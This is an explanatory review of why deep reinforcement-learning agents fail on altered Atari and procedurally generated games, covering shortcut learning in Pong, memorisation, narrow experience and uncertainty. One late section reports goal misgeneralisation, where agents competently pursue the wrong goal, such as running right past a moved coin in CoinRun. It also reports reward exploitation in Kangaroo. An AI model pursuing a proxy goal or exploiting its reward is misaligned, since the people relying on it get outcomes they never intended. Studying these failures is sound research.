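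They began by asking what should count as a new situation for an agent, and divided the possible states of a game into three sets:

- **On-policy states** are those the agent meets when it follows its own policy from the normal start.
- **Off-policy states** are those it could reach by playing differently, but normally doesn't.
- **Unreachable states** are valid positions that no series of moves can produce from the normal start.

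A game of Amidar cannot begin with a segment already filled in, because the player has to walk along a segment to fill it, and by then the enemies have moved.

Witty and colleagues argued that only unreachable states give a clear test of generalisation. An agent that keeps a table with one entry per state, and explores until it has visited every state it can reach, will play perfectly in on-policy and off-policy states. Yet few people would say that it generalises, because it only looks up entries, and it has no entry for an unreachable state. Unreachable states are also more practical for an outsider testing a finished agent, who may not know which off-policy states it visited in training but can be sure that it never visited an unreachable one.

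Their definition of good performance in a state s has two parts:

|v̂(s) − v_π(s)| < δ and v*(s) − v_π(s) < β

Here v̂(s) is the network's estimate of the return, v_π(s) is the return the agent obtains, and v*(s) is the best return possible. The thresholds δ and β are small, so the agent must predict its own return accurately and play nearly as well as possible. Nobody knows v* for Amidar, so the researchers measured the total score and the value error, v̂(s) − v_π(s).

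Witty and colleagues tested a DQN with a dueling network, double Q-learning and prioritised replay. It trained for about 50 million actions, until its score stopped rising. For the off-policy tests, it took control after 100 to 900 steps of play by a person or a different agent, or after 10 or 20 random moves in the middle of its own game. For the unreachable states, they made one of five changes before play began. They also trained a separate agent on each changed game to check how much a DQN could score there. The right-hand column gives that agent's score as a share of the main agent's score in the ordinary game.

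| Change | Score after training on the changed game |
|---|---|
| Add a vertical segment at a random place | 94% |
| Start the player at a random place away from the enemies | 90% |
| Fill in one to four segments | 77% |
| Move one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |

The main agent did worst when segments were already filled in or when the player started in a different place. In one example, filling in a single segment cut its score to about a tenth, even though this left the player slightly closer to finishing the level. After these two changes the agent mostly stood still, and it often died without tracing a single segment. Agents trained on the same changes reached 77% and 90% of the ordinary score, so the difficulty of the altered game explains only a small part of the failure.

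The result for removed enemies is much harder to interpret. An agent trained on the game with fewer enemies reached only 14%, although the game should be easier and the agent should do at least as well as usual. Witty and colleagues do not explain this figure. Something may have gone wrong in training, or varying the number of enemies may have made learning harder in some less obvious way. Whatever the cause, there is no sound benchmark for this condition, so a low score by the main agent cannot count as a failure to generalise.

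The network's value errors were small and centred on zero in the ordinary game. In off-policy and unreachable states it always overestimated its return, and the conditions with the largest errors had the lowest scores. Part of this pattern arises because the value error is the estimate minus the return the agent obtains. An agent that stands still and earns nothing will therefore show a large error even if its estimate is the same as in the ordinary game.

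Witty and colleagues then varied the training in three ways:

- **Longer training.** They saved the network after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million actions. The score in the ordinary game rose with training, while the less trained versions coped slightly better with changes.
- **Smaller networks.** Halving the fully connected layer to 256 units helped more than the other reductions in size. Removing a convolutional layer also helped, mainly when the enemies had changed.
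- **Random openings.** One agent began every training game with 50 random actions. It scored almost twice as much as the main agent from human starts and in the unreachable states, and it did better in every condition.

The random openings had the largest effect, and they point to a weakness in the experiment. Intervenidar is deterministic, each ordinary game starts from the same position, and the enemies follow a fixed timetable. Only its own exploratory moves forced the main agent to deal with enemies that were early or late. Some of its fragility may therefore come from a training setup that sticky actions were meant to replace. The random openings did not solve the problem, since they doubled the score but left it low.

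Agents that played better after a change did not necessarily have more reusable features. In a last experiment, Witty and colleagues gave the enemies a new way of moving, froze the convolutional layers and retrained the rest of the network for 25 million steps. The agents with random openings had no consistent advantage.

The results come from one game and one family of algorithms. *ToyBox* (2018) rebuilt several popular Atari games for similar purposes and tested whether Breakout agents met three behavioural requirements. A later version, *Toybox* (2019), added tests of whether agents avoid enemies in Amidar and use the shields in Space Invaders. It describes such interventions as impossible in ALE. But many of the original cartridges already contained game variants.

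### The console's own modes and difficulties

The Atari 2600 had switches that let players choose a game's mode and difficulty. ALE originally offered only the default settings. Machado and colleagues added the other single-player settings and called each combination of mode and difficulty a flavour. Farebrother and colleagues counted 48 games with more than one flavour, and 414 flavours across those games.

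One advantage of these variants over rebuilt games is that they are decades old, so nobody can have designed them to make DQN fail. The console's limited hardware also kept them fairly close to the default game. But a researcher has to accept whatever changes the designers combined in one setting, while Witty and colleagues could move a single enemy in their rebuilt game.

Farebrother and colleagues chose nine variants of four games. In Freeway, mode 1 adds buses and makes the traffic heavier and faster, and difficulty 1 sends the chicken back to the bottom of the screen after a collision. In mode 4, some cars speed up and slow down. The paper also describes mode 4 as a version of mode 1, but the scores fit the first description better. The variants of Hero, a game about rescuing miners from a cave, start at later levels. One mode of Breakout hides each brick until the ball hits it. The variants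 of Space Invaders have shields that move from side to side, a wider ship that is easier to hit, or aliens that are invisible until a shot hits them.

The researchers trained five DQN agents on the default version of each game for 50 million frames and tested each agent on 100 games of every variant. They used sticky actions throughout, so these agents could not rely on exact timing the way the Amidar agent might have. The table compares their zero-shot scores with those of a player that repeats one well-chosen action for the whole game and those of DQN agents trained on the variant itself for 50 million frames.

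| Variant | DQN from the default game | One repeated action | DQN trained on the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, changing speeds | 15.8 | 7.5 | 29.9 |
| Freeway, buses | 0.2 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Freeway, buses and harsher collisions | 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Hero, from level 5 | 82 | 76 | 1,425 |
| Hero, later start | 34 | 12 | 326 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43.4 | 1.8 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 193 | 754 |
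| Space Invaders, moving shields and wider ship | 140 | 181 | 699 |
| Space Invaders, hidden aliens | 179 | 175 | 518 |

In default Freeway, DQN averaged 31.4 crossings. Its score fell by half when some cars changed speed, though agents trained on that traffic reached 29.9. In the two variants with buses, it almost never crossed the road, but these variants are also very hard to learn. Agents trained directly on them averaged 4.8 and 0.0 crossings, so in the harder one, the DQN from the default game did no worse than agents trained there.

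A better comparison is a player that holds the joystick up and ignores the traffic. It makes 5.0 and 4.2 crossings in the two bus variants, more than the trained DQN. The same player makes 23.0 crossings in default Freeway, which is 78% of the human tester's score in DeepMind's evaluation, so much of a good score in this game takes no skill at avoiding cars.

Space Invaders provides cleaner evidence because the version with moving shields and a wider ship is no harder for DQN to learn. An agent trained on that version scored 699, the same as DQN's average in the default game. Agents trained on the default game scored 140 in the modified version, a drop of 80%, and again did worse than repeating a single action.

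Other results are less clear. In default Hero, the agents reached level 3 and sometimes level 4, so a variant that begins at level 5 tested them on mazes they had never entered. Farebrother and colleagues noted that level 5 introduces few new game mechanics and suggested that the agents had memorised routes. In Breakout, DQN kept 60% of its default score of 72.5 when the bricks were invisible. This is surprising because DQN was later found to lose nearly all of its score when the bricks had new colours, which shows that a change that seems larger to a person can reduce the score less.

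### Variant scores that rise and then fall

A network overfits when it keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. To check for overfitting, Farebrother and colleagues saved the Freeway agents every 500,000 frames and tested each saved version on the variants. In both bus variants, the score first rose with the default game's score, then fell back towards zero with further training. In the variant where cars change speed, the score rose and levelled off.

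Farebrother and colleagues concluded that the agents first learned something useful in every version, then refined it to suit the traffic of the default game. The scores for holding the joystick up suggest that the early lesson may have been simply to go up. An agent that has learned little else would make several crossings among the buses, while one that has also learned when to wait for cars at familiar speeds could stop in the wrong places and make none. This would also fit the small effect of training time in Amidar. Of the four games, though, only Freeway showed this rise and fall.

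### Dropout and L2 regularisation

Regularisation is a general name for methods that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. They are common in image classification, but researchers had rarely used them with DQN because they tested each agent on the game it had trained on. Farebrother and colleagues combined two of them. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, so that the network cannot rely on a few of them. They used a rate of 5% in the convolutional layers and 10% in the first fully connected layer. L2 regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to DQN's loss:

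L(θ) + λ‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights, and λ, which they set to 0.0001, controls the strength of the penalty.

With regularisation, the Freeway agents made 20.6 crossings among cars that change speed, up from 15.8. In the bus variants they made 5.8 and 4.4, up from 0.2 and 0.1. Both bus scores are higher than those of agents trained on these variants from scratch. They are also close to the 5.0 and 4.2 crossings made by holding the joystick up, and the differences are well within the variation between runs. Regularisation may have done little more in the bus variants than keep the agents moving up. Farebrother and colleagues noticed something similar at higher dropout rates, where scores went flat and the network may have preferred one action whatever was on the screen. At the rates they chose, the agents made nearly three times as many crossings among cars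 that change speed as holding the joystick up did, which shows that they responded to traffic.

They also tuned the dropout rate and λ on Freeway, trying many combinations to balance the default score against the scores on variants, which makes the Freeway results look better than they should. The other three games are a fairer test, and the benefits there were mixed. In Space Invaders, the average score with moving shields rose from 259 to 456, but with a standard deviation of 221 across the runs. When the ship was wider as well, the average barely changed, and scores on both Hero variants changed little.

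Regularisation also lowered the default score in all four games after 50 million frames, from 31.4 to 25.9 in Freeway and from 72.5 to 34.1 in Breakout. In the Breakout variant with hidden bricks, the regularised agents lost only 3 points, compared with 29 for ordinary DQN, but they still scored lower, at 31.0 against 43.4.

### Learning the variant from a trained network

Farebrother and colleagues thought regularisation might be more useful as preparation for further learning. They took networks trained on the default game, with and without regularisation, and trained them for another 50 million frames on each variant. They compared these fine-tuned networks with new ones trained on the variant for 100 million frames, so that both had played the same number of frames in total.

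| Variant | Fine-tuned, ordinary | Fine-tuned, regularised | New network, 100 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, changing speeds | 31.4 | 32.2 | 32.8 |
| Freeway, buses | 22.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| Freeway, buses and harsher collisions | 17.4 | 25.4 | 2.5 |
| Hero, from level 5 | 497 | 4,105 | 5,027 |
| Hero, later start | 93 | 211 | 324 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 69.1 | 96.1 | 55.2 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 926 | 1,034 | 980 |
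| Space Invaders, moving shields and wider ship | 799 | 920 | 907 |
| Space Invaders, hidden aliens | 574 | 583 | 568 |

The regularised networks outperformed the ordinary ones on all nine variants, sometimes by a small margin, and outperformed the new networks on six. Fine-tuning saves more training than the table suggests when a researcher wants agents for several variants, because one network trained on the default game can be the starting point for all of them. These results are more encouraging than those of Gamrian and Goldberg, whose pre-trained Breakout networks learned no faster than new ones. The results here do not measure zero-shot performance, because every fine-tuned agent had 50 million frames to learn the new game.

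The 25.4 crossings in the harsher bus variant also show that DQN can play this version well, which the zero-shot test left unclear. The score of 0.0 from scratch therefore reflects how hard it is to get started. In heavy traffic, an agent that moves at random may never reach the far side and so never be rewarded. Farebrother and colleagues suggested that an ordinary pre-trained network helps because it already tends to move up, so it reaches its first rewards sooner.

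A comparison of different layers supports that explanation. In the bus variant, agents that kept only the regularised convolutional layers, with the rest of the network reset, made 0.7 crossings, compared with 25.4 for agents that kept the whole network. If the main benefit had been better recognition of chickens and cars, the convolutional layers alone should have preserved more of it. In the Hero variant with the later start, however, keeping only the convolutional layers gave 455 points, compared with 211 for the whole network. The action values learned on the early levels seem to have hurt performance there.

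## Why the learned policies fail, as explained since 2018

The tests on altered games show that trained policies often fail, but they don't show why. Researchers have since offered four main explanations:

- The agent has memorised what to do in the situations it trained on.
- It has learned a rule that works as well as the intended one until the game changes.
- It has met too few situations to have reliable values for the rest.
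- Its policy is the best one only for a player who knows exactly which game this is.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same failure. The direct evidence from Atari is strongest for misleading rules and narrow experience. The main experiments on memorisation and on uncertainty about the game used mazes, photographs and computer-generated levels.

### Memorised mazes

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained A3C agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 small mazes and tested them on new mazes from the same generator. Some objects in a maze added points and others subtracted them, and the best possible total was always 2.1.

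A repeat of the experiment used arbitrary rewards to test how much the networks could memorise. Each object in a training maze had a 50% chance of having its reward reversed, and the reversals stayed the same each time that maze came up. An object's appearance was therefore no guide to its reward, so an agent could do well only by memorising individual mazes. The table gives average rewards for the best three agents on the simplest type of maze.

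| Training mazes | Normal rewards, training mazes | Normal rewards, new mazes | Arbitrary rewards, training mazes | Arbitrary rewards, new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, every agent had a perfect training score, including those that then failed in new mazes and those that solved them all, so the training score could not be used to predict which agents would fail. With arbitrary rewards, the agents still scored close to the maximum on 1,000 mazes, which shows how much a network of this kind can store.

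These experiments also limit what can be concluded from tests with sticky actions. Zhang and colleagues trained agents without added randomness, then tested them on the same mazes with sticky actions, random starting positions or both. Scores stayed high, even for agents that did badly in new mazes. Training with these disturbances helped a little with new mazes, but the agents could still fit arbitrary rewards almost perfectly. The Brute's memorised sequences fail under sticky actions, but a network can memorise a response to each position, so after a delay it responds to the position it is now in. DQN's good scores with sticky actions show that it doesn't rely on memorised sequences, but it could still have memorised responses to positions.

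An agent's performance in new mazes also depended on the design of its network. After training on 1,000 normal mazes, agents with convolutional layers scored 2.0 in new mazes, while those with only fully connected layers scored 1.6. Convolutional layers suit these mazes because an object's value doesn't depend on its position.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a sizeable gap between training and test scores even after training on 20,000 mazes. The agents saw only the 9 × 9 cells around them and had to remember where they had been, which also made their task harder.

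An Atari agent usually trains on a single game that always starts with the same layout, so it is closer to the agents trained on 10 mazes than to those trained on 10,000. Some failures on altered games, such as the Hero agents' poor scores in mazes they had never entered, look like memorisation. But the other explanations could also account for those failures, and Zhang and colleagues did not test Atari agents. They chose mazes for precise control over the task.

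They also pointed out that people memorise routines. If someone alters a bicycle so that turning the handlebars left turns the wheel right, an experienced rider may need months to relearn how to ride it. But the rider notices immediately that the old habit has failed and can think of something else to try. A fixed policy in a zero-shot test has no second system for noticing the failure and trying something else.

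### Two rules that agree in Pong

When two rules lead to equally good actions in every training situation, an agent that learns from the score has no basis for choosing the intended one, and more training on the same game cannot help. This problem is called underdetermination, and Pong is a clear example.

In Pong, each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the first to 21 points wins. The agent's score is its points minus the opponent's. Blüml and colleagues explain that the computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. It does this even while the ball travels away, so its paddle stays almost level with the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, recorded 100,000 frames of random play and found a 99.6% correlation between the heights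 of the ball and the opponent's paddle.

Let b be the height of the ball and e the height of the opponent's paddle. Suppose the agent moves its own paddle to the height

αb + (1 − α)e

where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 1 the agent tracks the ball, and with α = 0 it tracks the opponent. In ordinary Pong, b and e are nearly equal, so every value of α returns the ball. This is the same kind of tie as in the toy case of Song and colleagues, where decoration and useful information agreed throughout training.

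Now suppose the opponent hits the ball at a height of 60 pixels and stays there, while the ball reaches the agent's side at 120. An agent with α = 1 goes to 120 and returns it. An agent with α = 0.3 goes to 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 60 = 78, which is 42 pixels from the ball. The paddle is 16 pixels high, so it reaches 8 pixels either side of its centre. Ignoring the size of the ball, only agents with α above about 0.87 would return this shot.

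Delfosse and colleagues discovered the shortcut with an agent whose decisions a person can read. The agent receives a list of the objects on the screen, taken from the console's memory, and calculates relations such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations with PPO, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, which picks an action through simple comparisons. In ordinary Pong these agents averaged 17.2 points, about the same as PPO agents that learned from pixels (16.4). But when the researchers read the tree, they found that the agent moved its paddle according to the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

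They tested this by making the opponent invisible. It still played, so the ball moved as usual. Both the readable agents and the pixel agents dropped to about the level of random play, and DQN agents had similar drops. In a second test, the opponent stopped moving after each return. The HackAtari paper by Delfosse and colleagues gives the scores of PPO agents on this variant:

- trained and tested on ordinary Pong: 16.0
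- trained on ordinary Pong, tested with the stopping opponent: −12.6
- trained and tested with the stopping opponent: 18.1
- random play with the stopping opponent: −20.1

The stopping opponent is no harder to beat, since agents trained against it did slightly better than agents in the ordinary game. Agents trained on ordinary Pong still did better than random play. They may have relied partly on the ball, or some shots may have arrived near the height of the opponent's paddle.

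When the researchers removed the opponent from the readable agent's list of objects, the agent averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong and could also play against an invisible opponent. The agent therefore did not need the shortcut to get a high score.

The evidence is less direct for agents that learn from pixels, because nobody can read their rule from a tree. Making the opponent invisible also makes the picture unfamiliar, and the Breakout tests with added shapes showed that an unfamiliar picture alone can ruin an agent's play. The stopping opponent is a better test because every object looks normal, although the ball and the opponent appear in combinations new to the agent.

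### Why one shortcut wins

When different rules earn the same reward, other features of the learner, including its input, determine which one it learns. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on ordinary Pong with six kinds of input, most of which hide the background and keep only the areas that contain objects.

| Input | Ordinary Pong | Stopping opponent | Invisible opponent |
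|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale screen | 21 | −4.4 | not given |
| Objects as drawn, no background | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Objects as white boxes | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Boxes shaded by type of object | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| A separate layer for each type | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

All six agents won every point in ordinary Pong, but their scores against the stopping opponent ranged from 20 to −21. The agent given a list of object properties did worst, although Delfosse and colleagues had presented readable, symbolic input as the way to deal with the problem. Agents given masked images did much better without such a list. The list alone doesn't prevent an agent from learning a shortcut, but if the agent is readable, people can find the shortcut and remove it.

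The four agents with masked images lost nothing when the opponent was invisible, but three of them lost about nine to thirteen points when it stopped moving. This would make sense if the agents relied partly on the opponent's position, since a missing cue may do less harm than a misleading one. The results also varied considerably, ranging from −2 to 20 for white boxes, for example.

Researchers have suggested two reasons why an agent would rely on the opponent rather than the ball. Delfosse and colleagues note that the ball flickers, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide. Blüml and colleagues draw on work by Hermann and colleagues (2024), which suggests that networks tend to rely on whichever feature is simplest to extract, even if another is more informative. Blüml and colleagues suggest that masked images favour the ball because convolutional filters process small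 neighbourhoods, and the ball is the object that touches the agent's paddle. This is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate this effect, and masking helped less consistently in other games.

The Pong result is direct Atari evidence for underdetermination, because researchers identified the competing rule and then separated it from the intended one. Blüml and colleagues argue in their study of simplified games that score drops across many Atari games also reveal shortcuts. That is a reasonable suspicion, but a drop alone doesn't identify a shortcut, and narrow experience could also cause it.

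### What saliency maps missed

Researchers examined Pong agents for years before anyone noticed the shortcut. One of their main tools was the saliency map, an image that marks the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus et al., 2017) introduced a popular method that blurs one small patch of the screen at a time and measures how much the policy's output changes. Greydanus and colleagues used the maps to study successful agents and to look for the causes of bad decisions in unsuccessful ones.

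In Pong, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of an agent that returns the ball and tries to get it past the opponent. But a highlight shows only that an object affects the output, not how the network uses it. In the formula above, both the ball and the opponent matter for every α between 0 and 1. Blurring can hide either object, but it never puts them at different heights, which is when the rules disagree.

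In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims, across 11 papers, that used saliency maps to interpret agents' behaviour. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations, using A2C agents and rebuilt versions of Breakout and Amidar in which they could change the state of the game.

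**Tunnels in Breakout.** The saliency map was bright around a gap in the wall of bricks, consistent with the well-known idea that agents aim for tunnels, but it was poor evidence that the agent had a general concept of a tunnel. If the agent had such a concept, the bright area should follow the gap when the bricks move sideways. Instead, its brightness depended strongly on where the gap was. Atrey and colleagues measured the maps in this test, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still have aimed at some tunnels.

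In Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's character. Amidar is deterministic, so the agent might have been using the score to tell how far it had got along a familiar route. To test this, the researchers changed only the displayed score. Replacing it with random numbers or repeatedly resetting it to zero reduced the agent's reward, typically because the agent died early. But the score's brightness on the map followed nearly the same course as before, and changes in brightness correlated only weakly with changes in reward (between 0.04 and 0.27).

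In Amidar, measurements over 1,000 frames showed no substantial relationship between an enemy's brightness and its distance from the player, although nearby enemies had seemed brighter. Moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect on their brightness.

The Amidar score test is also some of the best Atari evidence for something like memorisation. The displayed score doesn't affect the enemies or the paths, but the agent's play depended on it. The test doesn't prove that the agent had stored a route, since an unfamiliar number could also have disturbed the network in some other way.

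Atrey and colleagues recommended using saliency maps to generate hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by changing the game, as Beylier and colleagues later did with the bricks in Breakout.

### States that a good player never visits

As an agent improves, it spends more time in a small part of the game. A good Pong player rarely sees the ball slip past its paddle, and an Amidar player with a settled route rarely enters the far corner early. Zhang and colleagues described how an agent that keeps exploiting what it knows can become so specialised in some states that it does badly in unfamiliar ones.

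DQN can fail in unfamiliar states because its loss function covers only states in the replay memory. The network still gives Q-values for other states, but they come from weights fitted to different screens. Errors in familiar states tend to get corrected during training, because an agent that overrates an action tries it, gets a worse result than it predicted and lowers its estimate. States it never visits get no such correction, and in a zero-shot test the weights can't change at all. This fits the finding of Witty and colleagues that their Amidar agent always overestimated its returns in altered states.

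Random exploration widens an agent's experience less than one might expect. With ε = 0.1 and 18 actions, the chance that DQN makes one particular random move is 1 in 180. Consider a detour made up of specific moves that the policy would never choose itself:

- For three moves in a row, the chance is 1 in 5.8 million, so the detour happens about nine times in 50 million choices.
- For five moves in a row, the chance is 1 in 189 billion, so it happens about once in 3,800 complete training runs.

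Exploration is much more varied at the start of training, when ε is close to 1, but the records from that period eventually drop out of the replay memory.

The best Atari evidence for this explanation is the improvement Witty and colleagues achieved in Amidar with random openings. They changed neither the network nor the algorithm, so the wider experience must have made the difference. Scores stayed low, though, so narrow experience was probably only part of the problem.

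Kangaroo illustrates a different gap in experience. According to Delfosse and colleagues, an agent can earn more by staying near the bottom and punching monkeys than by climbing to the joey, so agents tend not to climb. When the HackAtari tests removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts, the average score of PPO agents fell from 1,838 to 0. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the agents had never experienced a reward for reaching the end of the level. But PPO agents trained on the modified game also scored 0. The remaining rewards are evidently hard to find by trial and error, so the original agents' narrow experience cannot fully explain their failure.

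More exploration would not have revealed the Pong shortcut either, because the opponent follows the ball however the agent moves. Even random play produces the 99.6% correlation, so separating the two rules requires changing the game.

### Not knowing which game it is

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) gave a more theoretical explanation in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. Even the best possible policy for an agent's training games may be wrong for a new game, because the agent can no longer be sure how the game works.

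One of their examples is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so reading the map is the better strategy there. If it can read only 80% of the maps in new zoos, looking through the windows would succeed 15 percentage points more often, but training for the highest reward has taught the robot to read the map instead.

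Their experiment used a guessing game with photographs of clothing. The agent names the item in a photograph. A correct answer ends the game, while a wrong one costs a point and the agent has to guess again. Imagine a new photograph that, given everything the agent has learned, is a sneaker with probability 0.7, a sandal with probability 0.2 and a boot with probability 0.1. If the game stops after 20 guesses, three policies have these average scores:

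- **Always guess "sneaker".** This is right at once 70% of the time and otherwise wrong 20 times, so the average is 0.3 × (−20) = −6.
- **Work through the options.** Guessing sneaker, then sandal, then boot gives 0.2 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.4.
- **Guess at random, favouring likely answers.** A policy without memory can choose each answer with a probability proportional to the square root of its likelihood, here 52%, 28% and 20%. The average is about −1.6.

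The agent has learned the answer to every training photograph, so the first two policies both score 0 in training and the reward does not favor the second. Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN on this game. When the agent's first guess about a new photograph was wrong, it repeated that guess at every step. Versions that switched to random guesses or tried the options one by one had the same training score and did better on new photographs.

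The general argument treats the unknown game as a hidden part of the state. Let D be what the agent has learned in training, and let P(M | D) be the probability that the true game is M, given D. If J_M(π) is the return of policy π in game M, the expected return at test time is

J(π) = E[ J_M(π) ], with M drawn from P(M | D)

The agent sees the state s but not M, so it faces a partially observed problem even if the screen contains everything a fully informed player would need. The best policy for such a problem generally needs memory, because earlier results carry information about the hidden part. The best policy without memory may need to be random. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that the best policy can choose actions that would be suboptimal in every possible game. Looking through windows is an example, since a robot that understood the map would do better in any particular zoo.

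Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere does not solve the problem. In a maze, an agent should go straight to the exit if it recognises the layout and explore if it doesn't, so the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is.

Ghosh and colleagues tested a method based on this idea on four Procgen games. They trained four policies on overlapping samples of 200 levels, with a penalty for disagreement between them. On new levels, the combined policy did better than PPO in three games and about equally well in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of the random initial policy. The new method avoided that decline. These results support the theory but don't prove that uncertainty caused PPO's failures, because combining policies can help for other reasons. Combining policies without the penalty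 also beat PPO, but by less.

There is no comparable test on Atari games. DQN has the features that are risky according to the argument, because it nearly always picks the same action for the same four frames and cannot remember earlier ones. The Amidar agent that stood still until it died resembles the DQN that kept repeating a wrong guess. But the theory is harder to apply to an agent trained on only one game. Its experience provides almost no evidence about how other versions might differ, so P(M | D) would depend mainly on assumptions made before training.

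### Lost skill and wrong goals

When a game changes, an agent may stop doing anything useful, or it may keep playing skilfully but pursue something other than the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls the first a failure of capability generalisation and the second goal misgeneralisation.

Their main example is CoinRun, where the agent has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies as skillfully as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is another case of underdetermination, because "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training.

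This kind of failure can be hard to see from the score. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The coin is often on the way, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. When it missed the coin, it kept moving right.

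Langosco and colleagues also investigated what the agent had learned in place of the coin. They had trained it with PPO, so they could examine its critic as well as its policy. The critic gave high values to screens at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. Apparently the critic had learned to value the wall and the policy had learned to go right, and neither had learned about the coin.

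Other games produced similar results. Agents trained in a maze with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 cases. In a third game, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys. They trained with few keys and many chests, and when keys were plentiful, they went out of their way to collect more than they could use.

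In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level coped with coins anywhere in it. Both results fit the explanation that the agent ignored the coin because, in training, it had always been at the end of the level.

It can be difficult to say whether an agent has a wrong goal or no goal. Langosco and colleagues proposed comparing two probabilities for the path τ that it takes:

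p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over fixed rules d that pursue no goal

Here η is the prior probability of each reward function or rule. If the agent earns little reward but p_agent is higher, a different goal better explains its behaviour. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent walking to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for one that got stuck. The researchers acknowledged that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games.

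"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes learning the wrong goal as potentially more dangerous than losing skill. An incompetent system can cause accidents, but a competent one can use its abilities to bring about a bad outcome. The paper also distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from a badly chosen reward. A Kangaroo agent that punches monkeys instead of rescuing the joey scores highly because the game awards points for punching them. The CoinRun agent had a suitable reward and still learned to pursue something else.

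According to Langosco and colleagues, an agent can pursue a wrong goal competently only if its training was varied enough to give it robust skills. CoinRun agents train on many levels, but Atari agents usually train on one game. This may be why most failures on altered Atari games look like lost skill, as when the Amidar agent stands still or the Breakout agent misses the ball. Pong is harder to classify. If the opponent stops and the agent lines up with it, the agent is arguably pursuing the wrong goal quite accurately. If the opponent is invisible, the agent has nothing to line up with and plays no better than random.

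## Easier games and human players, 2024 to 2026

The Freeway variants with buses left it unclear whether agents failed because of their trained policies or because the new game was harder. Making the game easier is one way to settle this. If an agent that used to cross the road 30 times per game no longer crosses at all when every car is stopped, heavier traffic cannot be the reason.

A group centred on the Technical University of Darmstadt developed the main tests of this kind. Blüml and colleagues call a variant of a game a simplification if people keep or improve their scores on it, so they needed a way to alter Atari games and people to play the altered versions.

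### Altering a game while it runs

The source code of the Atari games is not public, so HackAtari, the software by Delfosse and colleagues, changes the games by editing the console's memory. Earlier projects had identified which memory cells hold the positions, colours and other properties of objects on the screen. In Freeway, cells 33 to 43 control how the cars move, and writing the same number into all of them gives every car the same speed.

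The game's program keeps running after an edit to its memory, so it can undo the edit. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in both cell 21 and cell 50. Changing cell 21 moves the paddle, but changing cell 50 has no effect because the program never uses that value and replaces it at the next step. To make the opponent stop after each return, HackAtari compares the ball's current and previous positions to detect when the ball is travelling towards the agent, and during that time it keeps writing the opponent's old height back into memory.

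HackAtari can repeat an edit at every step, make it once at the start of a game (to load another maze, for instance) or change the rewards. It had 50 variants of 16 games in 2024 and more than 224 variants of more than 33 games a year later. Some of these remove most of a game's difficulty:

- **Freeway.** All the cars stand still, some of them in new positions, and crossing the road becomes trivial.
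- **Kangaroo.** The monkeys and coconuts disappear, so the mother can climb safely to her joey.
- **Frostbite.** The player builds an igloo by jumping between drifting blocks of ice. In the variant, the blocks line up and stay still.

### A first comparison with people

In 2024 Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on several original games for 10 million frames. They also had at least three people practise each game and then play both the original and a variant. The table gives average scores for some of the variants. The middle column shows the scores of PPO agents that trained on the variant from the start.

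| Variant | PPO, original game | PPO, variant | PPO trained on variant | People, original game | People, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing with one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
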